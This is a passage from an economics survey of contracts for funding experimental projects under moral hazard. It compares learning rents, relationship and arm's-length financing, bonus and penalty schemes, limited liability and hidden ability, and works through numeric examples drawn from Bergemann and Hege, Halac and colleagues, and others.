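*a* ≥ (*c*/*R*)(1 + 1/(1 − *p*)^*n*).

The planner's condition is *a* ≥ *c*/*R*, without the additional term in the principal's condition. That term grows with *n* because a later trial raises the rewards the principal must promise for all the earlier ones. With four trials, the surplus is 4.51, the rent is 1.95 and her profit is 2.56. She stops at a belief of 0.291, almost three times the efficient stopping belief, and so loses about a quarter of the project's potential value. A good project succeeds within four trials 59 per cent of the time, and within ten trials 89 per cent of the time.

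This principal could fund more than four trials without losing money, but she stops there because part of the gain from a fifth would go to the agent as rent. Competing investors have no profit to protect, so the rent limits the length of their contracts only when it exceeds the whole surplus.

If the parties can sign contracts for only one trial at a time, each trial has to pay for itself. The investor must expect to recover the *cp* she puts in, and the agent must expect at least the *cp* he could have pocketed. The expected prize therefore has to cover the cost twice:

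*apR* ≥ 2*cp*, or *a* ≥ 2*c*/*R*.

The limit is 0.2 in the running example. The belief is 0.208 before the seventh trial and 0.173 before the eighth, so funding stops after seven trials at the latest. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, point out that this calculation assumes every trial is the agent's only chance. An agent who expects another offer next period can keep today's money and still try for the prize later. He may demand more than *cp* to work now, and funding may slow down or stop earlier.

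Giving out the money more slowly doesn't help under a long contract. Suppose the investor splits a trial costing 0.4 into two costing 0.2 each. The probability that a good project succeeds falls from 0.20 to 0.19, and the agent's rent rises from 0.40 to 0.41 because he has one more chance to postpone work. The best contract therefore funds every trial at full scale, except possibly a smaller one at the end.

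### Why better projects may still stop too soon

A larger prize increases the surplus for any number of trials but doesn't change the rent, because the rent depends on what the agent could pocket and what he would learn. A higher starting belief increases the surplus and lowers the rent. Better projects therefore get funding for longer. But the efficient number of trials also rises with the prize, and the rent grows more than proportionally with the number of trials.

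| Prize | Efficient trials | Competing investors who commit | One-period contracts, at the latest | Profit-maximising principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 40 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| 200 | 21 | 21 | 18 | 10 |

The table changes only the prize from the running example and counts only full trials. The problem is most severe for the project with the smallest prize, where competing investors fund two of seven worthwhile trials. At a prize of 200 they fund all the worthwhile trials, but a profit-maximising principal still stops after about half.

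Bergemann and Hege argue that even competing investors may never reach the efficient length, however good the project. This holds exactly if trials are very short and nobody discounts. At the efficient stopping point, the rent then exceeds the surplus by

*c* × ln(starting odds / stopping odds).

This is positive for every project worth starting, and it increases with the prize because a better project has lower stopping odds. Larger trials give the agent fewer chances to postpone work, so the result does not hold for every project when trials are larger, as the last row of the table shows.

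Discounting also narrows the gap, since it makes postponement less attractive. In Bergemann and Hege's example, the starting belief is 0.8, *p* is 0.08, *c* is 1 and the prize ranges up to 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, funding reaches the efficient length once the prize is about 6. With a factor of 0.99, investors fund only 39 full trials even at a prize of 10, when 43 would be efficient.

### Monitoring, failure payments and replacement

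Suppose the investor can pay for an inspection that proves whether the agent used the money properly. The agent then needs no reward for an inspected trial, because the investor can punish him if he diverts the funds. The inspection also makes earlier trials cheaper, because an agent who skips one no longer has a reward on the inspected trial to look forward to.

Bergemann and Hege find that inspections are most useful near the end of the project. In the ten-trial version of the running example, inspecting the first trial would save 2.05 in rent and inspecting the tenth would save 1.69. But the first inspection is certain to take place, while the project has only a 57 per cent chance of reaching the tenth trial. The saving per inspection carried out is therefore 2.98 at the tenth trial, compared with 2.05 at the first.

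Inspecting the ninth and tenth trials at 0.05 each would make the efficient length affordable. The surplus of 6.03 would cover both the rent, which would be 5.57 as in an eight-trial contract, and the average inspection cost of 0.06. These figures assume that an inspection is always accurate and that its result would stand up in court, and a rough progress report would save less.

Paying the agent after a failure makes the problem worse in this model. If he receives 0.1 when a single trial fails, pocketing the money brings him 0.5 instead of 0.4, so his rent rises to 0.5 and the reward for success has to rise from 4 to 4.1. Bergemann and Hege therefore recommend that the investor keep the proceeds from selling the company's equipment if the project closes. She can do this by holding debt alongside her shares, or by holding convertible preferred stock, which pays her first in a liquidation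 and can be exchanged for ordinary shares after a success. If she held only ordinary shares, the agent would receive part of the sale proceeds.

The investor can also replace the agent to limit how long he can postpone work. If a new, equally able agent takes over for each trial at no extra cost, none of them can pocket the money now and collect a reward later, so each earns a rent of only 0.4. In the running example, seven trials run this way would cost an average of 2.19 in rent, because an early success makes the remaining agents unnecessary, compared with 4.41 for a single agent. A profit-maximising investor would then run seven trials instead of four and keep 3.52 instead of 2.56.

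In Bergemann and Hege's setting, the founder owns the idea and receives the surplus, so he and the investor regard the new managers' rents as a cost. They replace him only if his own contract would end before the belief falls to 2*c*/*R*. In the running example they would keep him, because competing investors already fund eight trials, and with replacement the trials would stop at seven.

Replacement does help with a project that is very likely to be good but has a modest prize. If the starting belief is 0.95 and the prize is 5, with the other numbers unchanged, the founder could get funding for three full trials without replacement, although 16 are efficient. With replacement, he can run the first four and new managers can run three more. Bergemann and Hege note that venture capitalists often replace founders. Investors may do this for other reasons, such as wanting a manager with different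 skills, so the practice alone does not show that they are trying to reduce rents.

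## What changes when the principal cannot commit to stop

The profit-maximising principal in the running example wants to fund four trials and then stop. But once all four have failed, she expects to gain from funding a fifth. The belief is then 0.291, so the expected prize is 1.16. The trial costs 0.4 and the agent needs a rent of 0.4, which leaves her 0.36. The rewards she promised for success on the first four trials no longer matter, because none of them succeeded. She then has the same reason to fund a sixth trial and a seventh. The expected prize doesn't fall below 0.8, the sum of the cost and the rent, until the eighth.

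An agent who foresees this has less reason to succeed early, because a success on the first trial would now mean giving up six further rounds of funding instead of three. To make him work, the principal has to raise the reward for that success from 7.11 to 12.03. Her expected profit falls from 2.56 to 1.30, even though each extension was profitable when she agreed to it.

Bergemann and Hege study this problem in *The Financing of Innovation*, a 2001 working paper published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2005. They cite Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu, who found that bureaucratic systems of research funding are chronically bad at stopping projects. In the model, an entrepreneur and an investor sign a new contract every period and cannot commit to later terms. The entrepreneur again makes the offers, and the investor only has to break even. As with the one-period contracts described earlier,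 funding cannot continue below a belief of 2*c*/*R*, or 0.2 in the running example. Before then, the outcome depends on whether the investor can see how the entrepreneur uses the money.

### When the investor sees the diversion

Suppose the investor is close enough to the company to notice when the entrepreneur keeps the money, but could not prove it in court. Bergemann and Hege call this relationship financing. The investor can respond only by refusing to fund the next period. But nobody has learned anything about the project, so it is as promising as before. The entrepreneur can repeat his last offer, which still lets her break even. She has no reason to turn it down, so he can keep the money again.

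Delay matters here, so in the example both parties now discount at *r* = 10 per cent a year. Time runs continuously, and a fully funded good project succeeds at a rate of λ = 0.2 per year. Funding costs *c*λ, or 0.4 a year, so a year of work roughly corresponds to one trial.

If the investor always provided full funding, the entrepreneur could keep *c*λ a year for ever. This option is worth *c*λ/*r*, or 4. He will work only if honest work is worth at least as much to him. Near a belief of 0.2 that is impossible under full funding, because the project itself is worth almost nothing by then. The investor therefore has to release the money more slowly. In the model she accepts each offer only with some probability, which over many short periods amounts to a reduced flow. If she provides a fraction *f* of full funding, diverting for ever is worth *f* × *c*λ/*r*. Whenever funding is below full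 speed, this must equal the value *V* of working honestly:

*f* = *rV*/(*c*λ).

The investor only breaks even, so *V* is also the value of the whole project. Bergemann and Hege show that, over this range of beliefs,

*V* = *aR* − 2*c* + 2*c*(1 − *a*) × ln[2*c*(1 − *a*)/(*a*(*R* − 2*c*))].

The formula gives 3.23 at a belief of 0.5 and zero at 0.2. Funding therefore starts at 81 per cent of full speed and slows as failures accumulate.

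| Belief | Funding as a share of full speed | Years without success before reaching this belief | The same at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 41% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 12% | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 33 | 5.5 |
| 0.20 | 0% | never | 6.9 |

The investor never formally gives up, but after about a decade the project receives very little money. A planner would work at full speed for 11 years, until the belief reached 0.1, which would make the project worth 4.44 instead of 3.23. If the starting belief were above about 0.54, the project would get full funding at first, because honest work would be worth more than the 4 from diverting the money forever.

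The investor funds the project more slowly when the parties are more patient. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, diverting the funds for ever is worth 40, so the investor begins at only 8 per cent of full speed. The project is still worth 3.23, because the longer wait exactly cancels the benefit of lower discounting. Bergemann and Hege contrast this with standard models of repeated moral hazard, in which sufficiently patient parties can often come close to the efficient outcome.

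### When the diversion is hidden

In Bergemann and Hege's arm's-length financing, the investor cannot see how the entrepreneur uses the money. She expects him to work, so every period without a success lowers her belief in the project, even if he kept the funds. After a limited number of funded periods, her belief reaches 2*c*/*R* and she refuses to pay for more, so the project has a deadline even though nobody committed to one. The entrepreneur may know that the project deserves another chance, but he cannot get one on the old terms.

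The running example then gets full funding until the belief falls to 0.2, whatever the discount rate. Funding lasts 6.9 years instead of the efficient 11, so the investor abandons a quarter of good projects, while the planner would abandon a ninth.

More promising projects can have a slow start. Near the end, the entrepreneur has few chances left to postpone the work, but at the beginning he can keep the money and still look forward to years of generous funding. If the prize is more than 4*c*, funding may therefore begin below full speed and accelerate. While it is below full speed, the fraction is

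*f* = (*r*/λ) × (*aR* − 2*c*)/((2*a* − 1)*c*).

The next table applies both formulas to a project with a starting belief of 0.9 and a discount rate of 1 per cent, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Belief | Funding if the investor sees diversion | Funding if diversion is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 100% |

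If the prize is below 4*c*, funding slows over time whether or not the investor can see diversion, but it remains faster when she cannot. With a prize of 6, a belief of 0.8 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, she provides 33 per cent of full funding if she cannot see diversion and 6 per cent if she can.

### Why seeing less can be worth more

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the running example is worth 4.25 when diversion is hidden and 3.23 when the investor sees it. At 1 per cent, the values are 5.23 and 3.23. The investor breaks even either way, so the entrepreneur would choose an investor who cannot see diversion.

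The reason is easiest to see with separate trials and no discounting. When diversion is hidden, seven trials are then possible. The entrepreneur offers the investor just enough to break even, so he keeps 16 of the prize of 20 if the first trial succeeds. If he always works, his expected payoff from all seven trials is 5.71.

Suppose the agent keeps the first 0.4 and the investor doesn't notice. The terms for the remaining six trials then reflect her belief of 0.444, while his own belief is still 0.5. Those trials are worth 5.14 to him, for a total of 5.54, so he does better by working. If the investor had noticed, her belief would also still be 0.5, and he could ask for all seven trials again. His total would then be 6.11, so he would choose to keep the money.

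If the agent had run the first trial honestly and failed, he would have had six trials left, worth 4.57. Secretly skipping that trial raises this value by 0.57, because he is more optimistic about the same six trials than he would be after a failure. This gain is the source of the learning rent, and an investor who watches him removes it. But she also lets him start again with seven trials, which raises the value of his position by 1.14, twice the gain she removed.

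The comparison has the same result at other beliefs. The project's value to the entrepreneur falls to zero at a belief of 2*c*/*R*, so above that point it rises more than proportionally with the belief. Restarting at the old belief is therefore worth more than being privately optimistic about a shorter future. Bergemann and Hege prove for their continuous-time model that, at every belief, funding is at least as fast when diversion is hidden as when it is observed.

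In *Arm's Length Relationships*, Jacques Crémer (1995) had already shown a related result for firms. Cheaper information about an agent's performance can weaken his incentives, because a better-informed principal finds it harder to commit to a threat.

Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Alessandro Bonatti and Hörner in which colleagues work on a joint project and all benefit from the first success. They work harder when they cannot see one another's effort. If one of them visibly shirks, the others remain more optimistic about the project than they would have been after real work, so they do more of the work later. The result reverses if the project can produce only bad news. Work without a breakdown is then encouraging, so a colleague who visibly shirks leaves the others less hopeful and less willing to work. Being unable to see effort helps in the venture model for a similar reason,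 since failure there makes people more pessimistic.

In the 2001 version of their paper, Bergemann and Hege call the advantage of arm's-length financing surprising and rank it clearly above relationship financing. In the 2004 revision and the 2005 published version, they instead describe a trade-off between the lack of commitment in relationship financing and the information rents in arm's-length financing. In all three versions, they find that funding stops too early under both types of financing.

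### What the comparison depends on

The investor's knowledge hurts her only because she cannot commit to stop. With a firm stopping date, the same knowledge would let her fund more trials, because she would owe no learning rent. An outside deadline, such as a patent's expiry, can have the same effect. If the deadline allows only two trials, an agent who keeps the money for one cannot get that trial back, and the investor saves the learning rent of 0.05 by watching him. Bergemann and Hege therefore expect relationship financing to do better when the time limit is short enough.

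It also matters whether the investor can credibly threaten to punish a past diversion of funds. Suppose a project is already known to be good, with a prize of 10 and a discount rate of 2 per cent. Relationship financing provides 30 per cent of full funding, and the project is worth 6. If the investor instead offered full funding and threatened to cut it to 30 per cent if she ever saw a diversion, the entrepreneur would work and the project would be worth 7.27. But after a diversion he would gain from returning to full funding and she would lose nothing by agreeing, so they would probably renegotiate. Bergemann and Hege rule out such threats for this reason. An investor who cares about her reputation with other entrepreneurs might still carry one out, and being able to see diversions would then be useful to her.

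Arm's-length financing also requires that the investor not learn how the entrepreneur uses the money. Once her belief has fallen to 0.2, she might want to inspect the accounts, and an entrepreneur who had kept the money would be glad to let her. Bergemann and Hege assume that she cannot decide to start monitoring later. They find this plausible if she lacks the staff or expertise to monitor the company, but it is less convincing if she could monitor it but prefers not to.

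Changing who makes the offers has a smaller effect. Under relationship financing, whenever funding is below full speed, the whole expected prize is needed to let the investor break even and give the entrepreneur an incentive. This leaves no surplus to bargain over, so funding stays the same if the investor makes the offers. With hidden diversion and a prize above 4*c*, some surplus remains near the end of the project. If the investor gets it, the entrepreneur expects to gain less from continuing and is easier to motivate earlier, so funding can run at full speed for longer.

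Long-term contracts help for the same reason, even if the parties can renegotiate them. They let the investor offset losses in some periods with profits in others. In the running example, such a contract would let funding continue below a belief of 0.2 if diversion is hidden. It would change nothing if diversion is visible, because the project starts below 0.54 and no period yields a surplus to offset losses in another. Bergemann and Hege suggest that competition between research teams might also help, despite the duplicated work, because an entrepreneur who keeps postponing may lose the prize to a rival.

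### When the principal makes the offers

Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, study a principal who makes the offers herself, cannot commit to future actions and cannot see what the agent does. The more the agent expects to earn after a failure, the more she must pay him to work now. They call this a dynamic agency cost, and it is why the first reward in the running example rose to 12.03 once the agent expected six more trials.

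The principal may therefore delay funding on purpose. Waiting reduces the present value of the agent's future rents, which makes him cheaper to motivate today. If she could delay the fifth, sixth and seventh trials long enough to halve their present value to both parties, her profit would rise from 1.30 to 1.93, halfway to the 2.56 she could earn by stopping after four trials. The delay also halves the surplus from those trials, but the agent's rent falls by about twice as much as the surplus does.

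A simple promise to wait is no more credible than a promise to stop. After four failures, the principal would expect to earn 0.27 from the remaining trials by starting them immediately, but only half that by waiting. The delay therefore has to be part of an equilibrium, in which neither party can gain by changing its behaviour alone. In a Markov equilibrium, behaviour depends only on current circumstances, such as the belief, so past conduct matters only if it has changed those circumstances. Hörner and Samuelson also find non-Markov equilibria that are better for the principal than the Markov one, and sometimes better for both parties.

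The efficient equilibria begin with as much experimentation as possible and then switch to the worst continuation that is itself an equilibrium. Early work is the most valuable because the belief is still high. The second phase leaves the agent little to gain from prolonging the project, so he is cheaper to motivate in the first. This partly substitutes for a stopping date, and the principal doesn't need to be able to commit to it, because she cannot gain by departing from it alone. However, some worthwhile trials happen late or not at all. In an earlier summary of the research, Samuelson describes the relationship as either weakening or ending inefficiently early.

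Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, attributes the early concentration in both Bergemann and Hege's and Hörner and Samuelson's models to a conflict between an agent who wants to prolong the project and a principal who wants it to succeed quickly. In Wu's model, the investor and the entrepreneur both want quick success, but the entrepreneur spends too long on each approach before trying a new one. The investor still has a reason to offer him a larger share for early success, because approaches he adds early can speed up the work from then on. A contract that gives a larger share for early success is therefore not enough to show that the investor fears delay.

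The principal and agent can disagree about when to stop even when the agent has no share in the prize. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022) considers an agent who benefits from the funds for as long as the project runs, while all the profit goes to a principal who cannot commit to an investment policy. The agent tries to prolong the project by choosing what information to provide about it. The principal's decision to stop is irreversible, so the agent, unlike Bergemann and Hege's entrepreneur, cannot ask to start again.

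## Contracts that restore the efficient number of trials

A principal can get the efficient number of trials by selling the project to an agent who can afford the price of 6.03. Once the agent has paid, he decides whether to run another trial by weighing its cost of 0.4 against his chance of winning 20. The planner makes the same comparison, so both stop after ten failures.

### Selling the project

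An agent who has paid a price *F* expects to earn *S* − *F* from a plan for working and stopping, where *S* is the plan's expected surplus. Since *F* is the same for every plan, he chooses the one with the highest *S*, which is ten trials with a surplus of 6.03. He will therefore accept any price up to 6.03. No contract can earn the principal more than this, because the two of them have only 6.03 to share and the agent won't sign a contract he expects to lose money on.

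The agent can still secretly skip a trial and end up more optimistic than the principal, but he gains nothing by it, because the 0.4 he saves is his own and postponing a trial does not increase what he earns from it.

The argument assumes that neither party minds risk, the agent has the money, the principal keeps her word and both know how able he is. Under these assumptions, Halac and colleagues prove that the principal gets the efficient number of trials and the entire surplus. In their version, the principal keeps the project, the agent pays her an entry fee, and she pays him a bonus equal to the full value of a success. This suits projects whose results only the principal can use, such as a drug that needs her factories. Halac and colleagues also describe such a contract as a sale in which the seller promises to buy back the output. Contract farming often works this way.

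The bonus can be less than 20. Before the tenth trial the belief is 0.118, so a bonus of 16.90 is just enough to make that trial worth the agent's effort. The fee then falls to 4.65, which is all the cash the agent now needs. The principal receives the fee for certain and keeps 3.10 of the prize if the agent succeeds, which again gives her 6.03 on average.

### Bonuses, advances and penalties

Publishers often pay an author an advance that he has to return if he doesn't deliver an acceptable book on time. Halac and colleagues prove that for every contract there is a bonus contract and a penalty contract with the same incentives and payoffs.

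The proof works by counting outcomes. A contract for *T* trials can end in *T* + 1 ways, with a success on one of the trials or with no success. Each party cares only about the net payment in each case. With an entry fee of 6.03 and a bonus of 20, the agent gains 13.97 if he succeeds and loses 6.03 if he doesn't. The principal could produce the same net payments by paying him 13.97 at the start and demanding 20 after the tenth failure.

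The principal can replace a bonus that changes over time with an advance and a penalty after each failure. The two-trial contract for an agent who can divert funds paid 4.9 for success on the first trial and 4.5 for success on the second. The principal could instead advance him 4.9, then take back 0.4 after the first failure and the remaining 4.5 after the second. Each penalty equals the drop in the bonus at the next trial, and the last penalty equals the last bonus. If the parties discount the future at the same rate, they can adjust the amounts for the dates of payment.

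The bonus and penalty contracts are no longer equivalent if the agent can leave. Under the penalty contract, an author who has received an advance of 13.97 and expects to owe 20 if he fails would do best to disappear with the money. Under the bonus contract, he has already paid the fee and can only gain by staying. Halac and colleagues point out that penalty contracts therefore work only if the principal can enforce repayment.

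Reclaiming only the advance also gives weaker incentives than a sale, because an author who fails ends up with nothing, whereas a buyer of the project who fails loses 6.03.

### When the agent cannot pay

Suppose the agent has no money, so limited liability rules out both the fee and the penalty. Each trial costs him 0.4 in effort, and the principal gives him no funds he could divert.

In a two-trial contract, the second trial needs a bonus of 4.5, as before. An agent who worked on the first trial then just breaks even on the second. An agent who skipped the first trial still has a belief of 0.5 and gains 0.05 from the second. To make him work on the first trial, the principal must offer a bonus *w* with

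0.1*w* − 0.4 ≥ 0.05,

which gives 4.5 again.

The same reasoning applies to longer contracts. With a constant bonus and no discounting, the agent cares only about how many trials he runs, so skipping the first of five is worth the same to him as stopping after four. He will run all *T* trials if the last one, where his belief is lowest, is worth the effort. This requires a bonus of

2(1 + 1.25^(*T* − 1)).

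If the principal lowered the bonus for an earlier trial, he would skip that trial and work on the later ones. His rent is

(1 − 0.8^*T*) × 1.25^(*T* − 1) − 0.2*T*.

| Trials | Constant bonus | Surplus | Agent's rent | Left for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.84 | 0.05 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 5.13 | 3.79 | 0.16 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 5.91 | 4.51 | 0.35 | 4.16 |
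| 5 | 6.88 | 5.05 | 0.64 | 4.41 |
| 6 | 8.10 | 5.44 | 1.05 | 4.39 |
| 7 | 9.63 | 5.71 | 1.61 | 4.10 |
| 8 | 11.54 | 5.89 | 2.37 | 3.52 |
| 9 | 13.92 | 5.99 | 3.36 | 2.63 |
| 10 | 16.90 | 6.03 | 4.65 | 1.38 |

These rents equal the learning rents in the contract where the agent could divert funds. An agent who handles money also receives 0.4 for every trial in the contract, even if an early success makes some of them unnecessary. If everyone knew the project was good, a bonus of 2 would cover the agent's effort, and he would earn no rent however long he worked.

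A profit-maximising principal stops after five trials, with a bonus of 6.88. The fifth trial adds 0.54 to the surplus and 0.29 to the agent's rent, but a sixth would add more to the rent (0.41) than to the surplus (0.39). A good project succeeds within five trials 67 per cent of the time.

It is no accident that she runs half of the ten efficient trials. After *n* failures, the planner wants another trial if

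starting odds × (1 − *p*)^*n* ≥ *c*/(*R* − *c*).

The principal's condition has 2*n* in place of *n*, so she runs half the efficient number of trials, rounded up, whatever the prize. If the prize is 10, she runs 4 trials instead of the efficient 7, and if it is 200, she runs 11 instead of 21.

The agent's poverty alone does not rule out ten trials. A principal who paid a bonus of 16.90 would get all ten and keep 1.38. If she only needed to break even, like a foundation offering an award, she could pay the full 20 and charge nothing, and the agent would run ten trials and keep the whole surplus. But when the agent can divert funds, even investors who only break even can fund at most eight full trials.

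It also helps if the agent has a little wealth. If he can pay a fee of 1, the principal does best with six trials. This rises to seven trials with a fee of 2, eight with a fee of 3 and nine with a fee of 4, and she chooses all ten once he can pay about 4.6.

Halac, Kartik and Liu's *Supplementary Appendix for “Optimal Contracts for Experimentation”* adds limited liability to a model with two agents of different ability. It assumes no discounting and considers the case where it is efficient for the abler agent to work longer. Neither agent works past his efficient stopping point, and the abler one works at least as long as the other. Both typically stop too early and earn a rent. The less able agent's bonus is constant and equals his cost of effort divided by his chance of success on the last trial. The bonuses in the table are derived the same way.

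The principal would never profit from inducing too many trials. To get an eleventh trial in the running example, she would have to offer a bonus of 20.63, which is more than the prize, and she collects no entry fee that could cover the loss.

In their main paper, Halac and colleagues also mention a milder rule that caps the agent's penalties at the amount of his advance. They conjecture that it would lead to similar results. In the running example, the result is the same, because an advance of 6.88 that the agent must return after five failures is equivalent to a bonus of 6.88 for success.

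### Why rewards fall, stay constant or rise

Researchers seem to disagree about whether an agent should earn more for succeeding early or late. The reward for success usually falls towards the end of the contract in Bergemann and Hege's model, rises in that of Halac and colleagues, and can be constant in Li's. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about discounting and about whether the agent handles the money.

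If he supplies only effort, the cheapest bonus for each trial before the last is

bonus now = (1 − *δ*) × *c*/*a* + *δ* × next bonus,

where *δ* is the discount factor and *c*/*a* is the bonus that a one-trial contract would need at the current belief *a*. The last bonus is simply *c*/*a*. Halac and colleagues derive this rule for the less able of their two agents, and Li finds the same form under limited liability when the principal can see any promising findings. Without discounting, the current bonus equals the next one, so it stays constant throughout. With discounting, the agent is less tempted to postpone the work, and the principal can bring the early bonuses closer to *c*/*a*. Because *c*/*a* increases as the belief falls, the bonus rises over time.

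If the agent can divert funds, the reward must also cover the present value of the funding he loses by succeeding. That amount shrinks as the contract nears its end, which puts downward pressure on the reward.

The following table shows both effects in a five-trial contract.

| Trial | Effort only, *δ* = 1 | Effort only, *δ* = 0.8 | Funds to divert, *δ* = 1 | Funds to divert, *δ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
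| 1 | 6.88 | 5.60 | 8.48 | 6.54 |
| 2 | 6.88 | 6.00 | 8.08 | 6.78 |
| 3 | 6.88 | 6.38 | 7.68 | 6.95 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 6.69 | 7.28 | 7.01 |
| 5 | 6.88 | 6.88 | 6.88 | 6.88 |

The last column shows the rise and later fall that Bergemann and Hege found possible with enough discounting.

Each of these schedules keeps the agent working at the lowest cost to the principal. A principal who can charge an entry fee to an agent of known ability need not economise on bonuses, because she recovers the rent through the fee. She can pay a constant bonus of 20 at any discount factor. The shape of the schedule matters when she cannot recover the rent, for example because the agent has limited liability or knows his own ability better than she does.

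Rewards can also fall over time when the agent handles no money. In *Getting It Done*, Mason and Välimäki (2015) study an agent whose hidden effort affects the chance of completing a project in each period. When the principal can commit, the agent's wage for completion and his value from continuing both decline over time, which gives him a reason to work now. Without commitment, the wage also declines in the principal's best equilibrium, but it is constant in her worst.

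In standard models of repeated moral hazard, the agent hides how much he works, and the best contracts defer more of his pay. In Wu's model, the reward is larger for early success, which Wu attributes to the agent hiding which approaches he tries.

Rising rewards may tempt an agent to hide a success until the bonus is higher. With discounting, the schedule in the table avoids this. An agent who succeeds on the first trial can take 5.60 immediately, while the next bonus of 6.00 is worth only 4.80 to him if he waits. Halac and colleagues prove that their bonuses never rise fast enough to reward such a delay. Li notes that without discounting, any increase would reward it. Bonuses can rise even then, when the agent privately sees promising findings.

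### What a deadline does

After a sale, the contract needs no deadline, because the agent stops by himself after ten failures. An earlier deadline would only reduce what he is willing to pay. With a deadline of five trials, he would pay 5.05 instead of 6.03.

A constant bonus for effort also needs no separate deadline. At 6.88, a sixth trial would earn the agent 0.34 on average and cost him 0.4, so he stops after five. But the principal has to commit to keeping the bonus at 6.88. After five failures she would want to raise it to 8.10, because a sixth trial would then bring her an expected profit of 0.59. An agent who expects the increase will not work for 6.88 beforehand. If she cannot commit, and he expects her to keep raising the bonus as long as another trial is profitable, she has to pay 16.90 from the start. The agent then runs all ten trials, the efficient number, but her profit falls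 from 4.41 to 1.38.

A contract that pays an advance needs a deadline that sets when the agent has to repay it. Without one, he would have no reason to work.

The deadline is just as important when the agent can divert funds, because without it he would keep collecting 0.4 per period without working. Moving the deadline from the fourth trial to the fifth also raises the reward he must get for success on the first trial, from 7.11 to 8.48. When he can shirk but not divert funds, that reward rises from 5.91 to 6.88.

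Limited liability and a fixed end date also interact in models without a project of unknown quality. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) modifies a standard model by Holmström and Paul Milgrom by assuming that the agent can't pay the principal. It finds that the principal must leave the agent additional rent, with larger bonuses and smaller penalties.

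### When a sale fails

Founders and scientists can rarely afford to buy the project. If the trials require money as well as effort, the buyer needs 6.03 for the project and up to 4.00 to run it, and has a 55 per cent chance of losing it all. A founder with some savings could instead invest alongside others. In the running example, competing investors would fund all ten trials if he contributed 2.62, the amount by which his rent would otherwise exceed the surplus.

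*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) considers an agent whose apparent successes can lead the principal to launch something harmful. Giving the agent a share of the launch's value does not discourage wasteful experiments, because limited liability protects him from the losses. In this model, the best contract combines a bonus for a launch with a capped share of its value.

The sale can also fail because the principal breaks her promise. Suppose only she can use a success, and the agent expects her to bargain the promised 20 down to 10 once he has produced one. He will then plan for only seven trials and pay at most 1.76 to enter the contract. Owning the project protects him only if he can sell the result to someone else.

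Risk is an obstacle even when the agent is wealthy and the principal is honest. Suppose an agent values an even chance of winning 20 the same as a certain 7.60, and his dislike of risk does not depend on his wealth. If he counts his effort as a money cost, he will pay at most 3.27 for the project and give up after eight trials. The principal could take on some of the risk by lowering both the price and the bonus, but a lower bonus gives the agent less reason to continue after a run of failures.

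## When the agent knows his own ability

To sell a project at the right price, the principal has to know how likely the agent is to succeed. Halac and colleagues study the case where only the agent knows this. Their agent has either high or low ability, and the principal cannot see whether he works. He has enough money to pay an entry fee, and she can commit to a contract.

Suppose that, if the project is good, an able agent succeeds on one trial in five, as in the running example, and a less able agent succeeds on one in ten. Each trial costs either agent 0.4 in effort.

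### Why an able agent may stop sooner

The able agent's next trial is worth its cost as long as his belief is at least 0.1, while the less able agent needs a belief of at least 0.2. Even so, it is efficient for the able agent to stop sooner, after ten failures rather than 14, because he learns more from each failure. A failed trial multiplies his odds by 0.8, compared with 0.9 for the less able agent. After eight failures his belief is 0.144 and the less able agent's is 0.301, so his chance of success on the ninth trial is 2.9 per cent, slightly below the other's 3.0 per cent.

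For a success chance *p*, a trial cost *k* and a prize *R*, Halac and colleagues' formula gives the efficient number of trials as

1 + ln[*k* / ((*pR* − *k*) × starting odds)] / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded down to a whole number.

| Chance of success per trial on a good project | Belief at which to stop | Efficient trials | Good projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.400 | 8 | 34% |
| 0.10 | 0.200 | 14 | 77% |
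| 0.20 | 0.100 | 10 | 89% |
| 0.40 | 0.050 | 6 | 95% |
| 0.80 | 0.025 | 3 | 99% |

The number of trials an agent should run first rises with his ability, because each trial is more productive. It then falls, because a few failures by a more able agent are enough to show that the project is probably bad.

### Hidden effort and hidden ability together

Hidden effort alone does no harm, because a principal who knows the agent's ability can sell him the project. An able agent would pay 6.03 and a less able one 3.37.

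Hidden ability does no harm either if the principal can see the agent work. She can pay him 0.4 for each trial he runs and let him choose between a 10-trial and a 14-trial contract. Both contracts only cover his costs, so he has no reason to lie about his ability.

Neither solution works when both effort and ability are hidden. An agent paid for each trial would collect the 0.4 without working. If the principal sells the project for 3.37, an able agent buys it and keeps 2.66 of its value. If she asks for 6.03, a less able agent refuses. When half of all agents are able, she earns 3.37 at the low price and an average of 3.02 at the high one.

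She can earn 3.54 by offering a choice of two contracts.

| Intended for | Entry fee | Bonus for success | Trials allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able agent | 3.98 | 20.00 | 10 |
| Less able agent | 1.05 | 13.29 | 9 |

The less able agent just breaks even. An able agent would gain 2.05 by taking the less able agent's contract, so the principal has to leave him the same amount in his own. She does this by lowering his entry fee from 6.03 to 3.98.

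The less able agent stops after nine trials instead of 14 because a longer contract would tempt the able agent more. To keep the less able agent working for 14 trials, the principal would have to offer a bonus of 19.74, and an able agent who took that contract would gain 2.65. Cutting the last five trials costs the principal 0.27 for each less able agent and saves her 0.60 for each able one.

Halac and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. In the best pair of contracts, the able agent works for the efficient length of time. The less able agent never works longer than is efficient and usually stops too soon.

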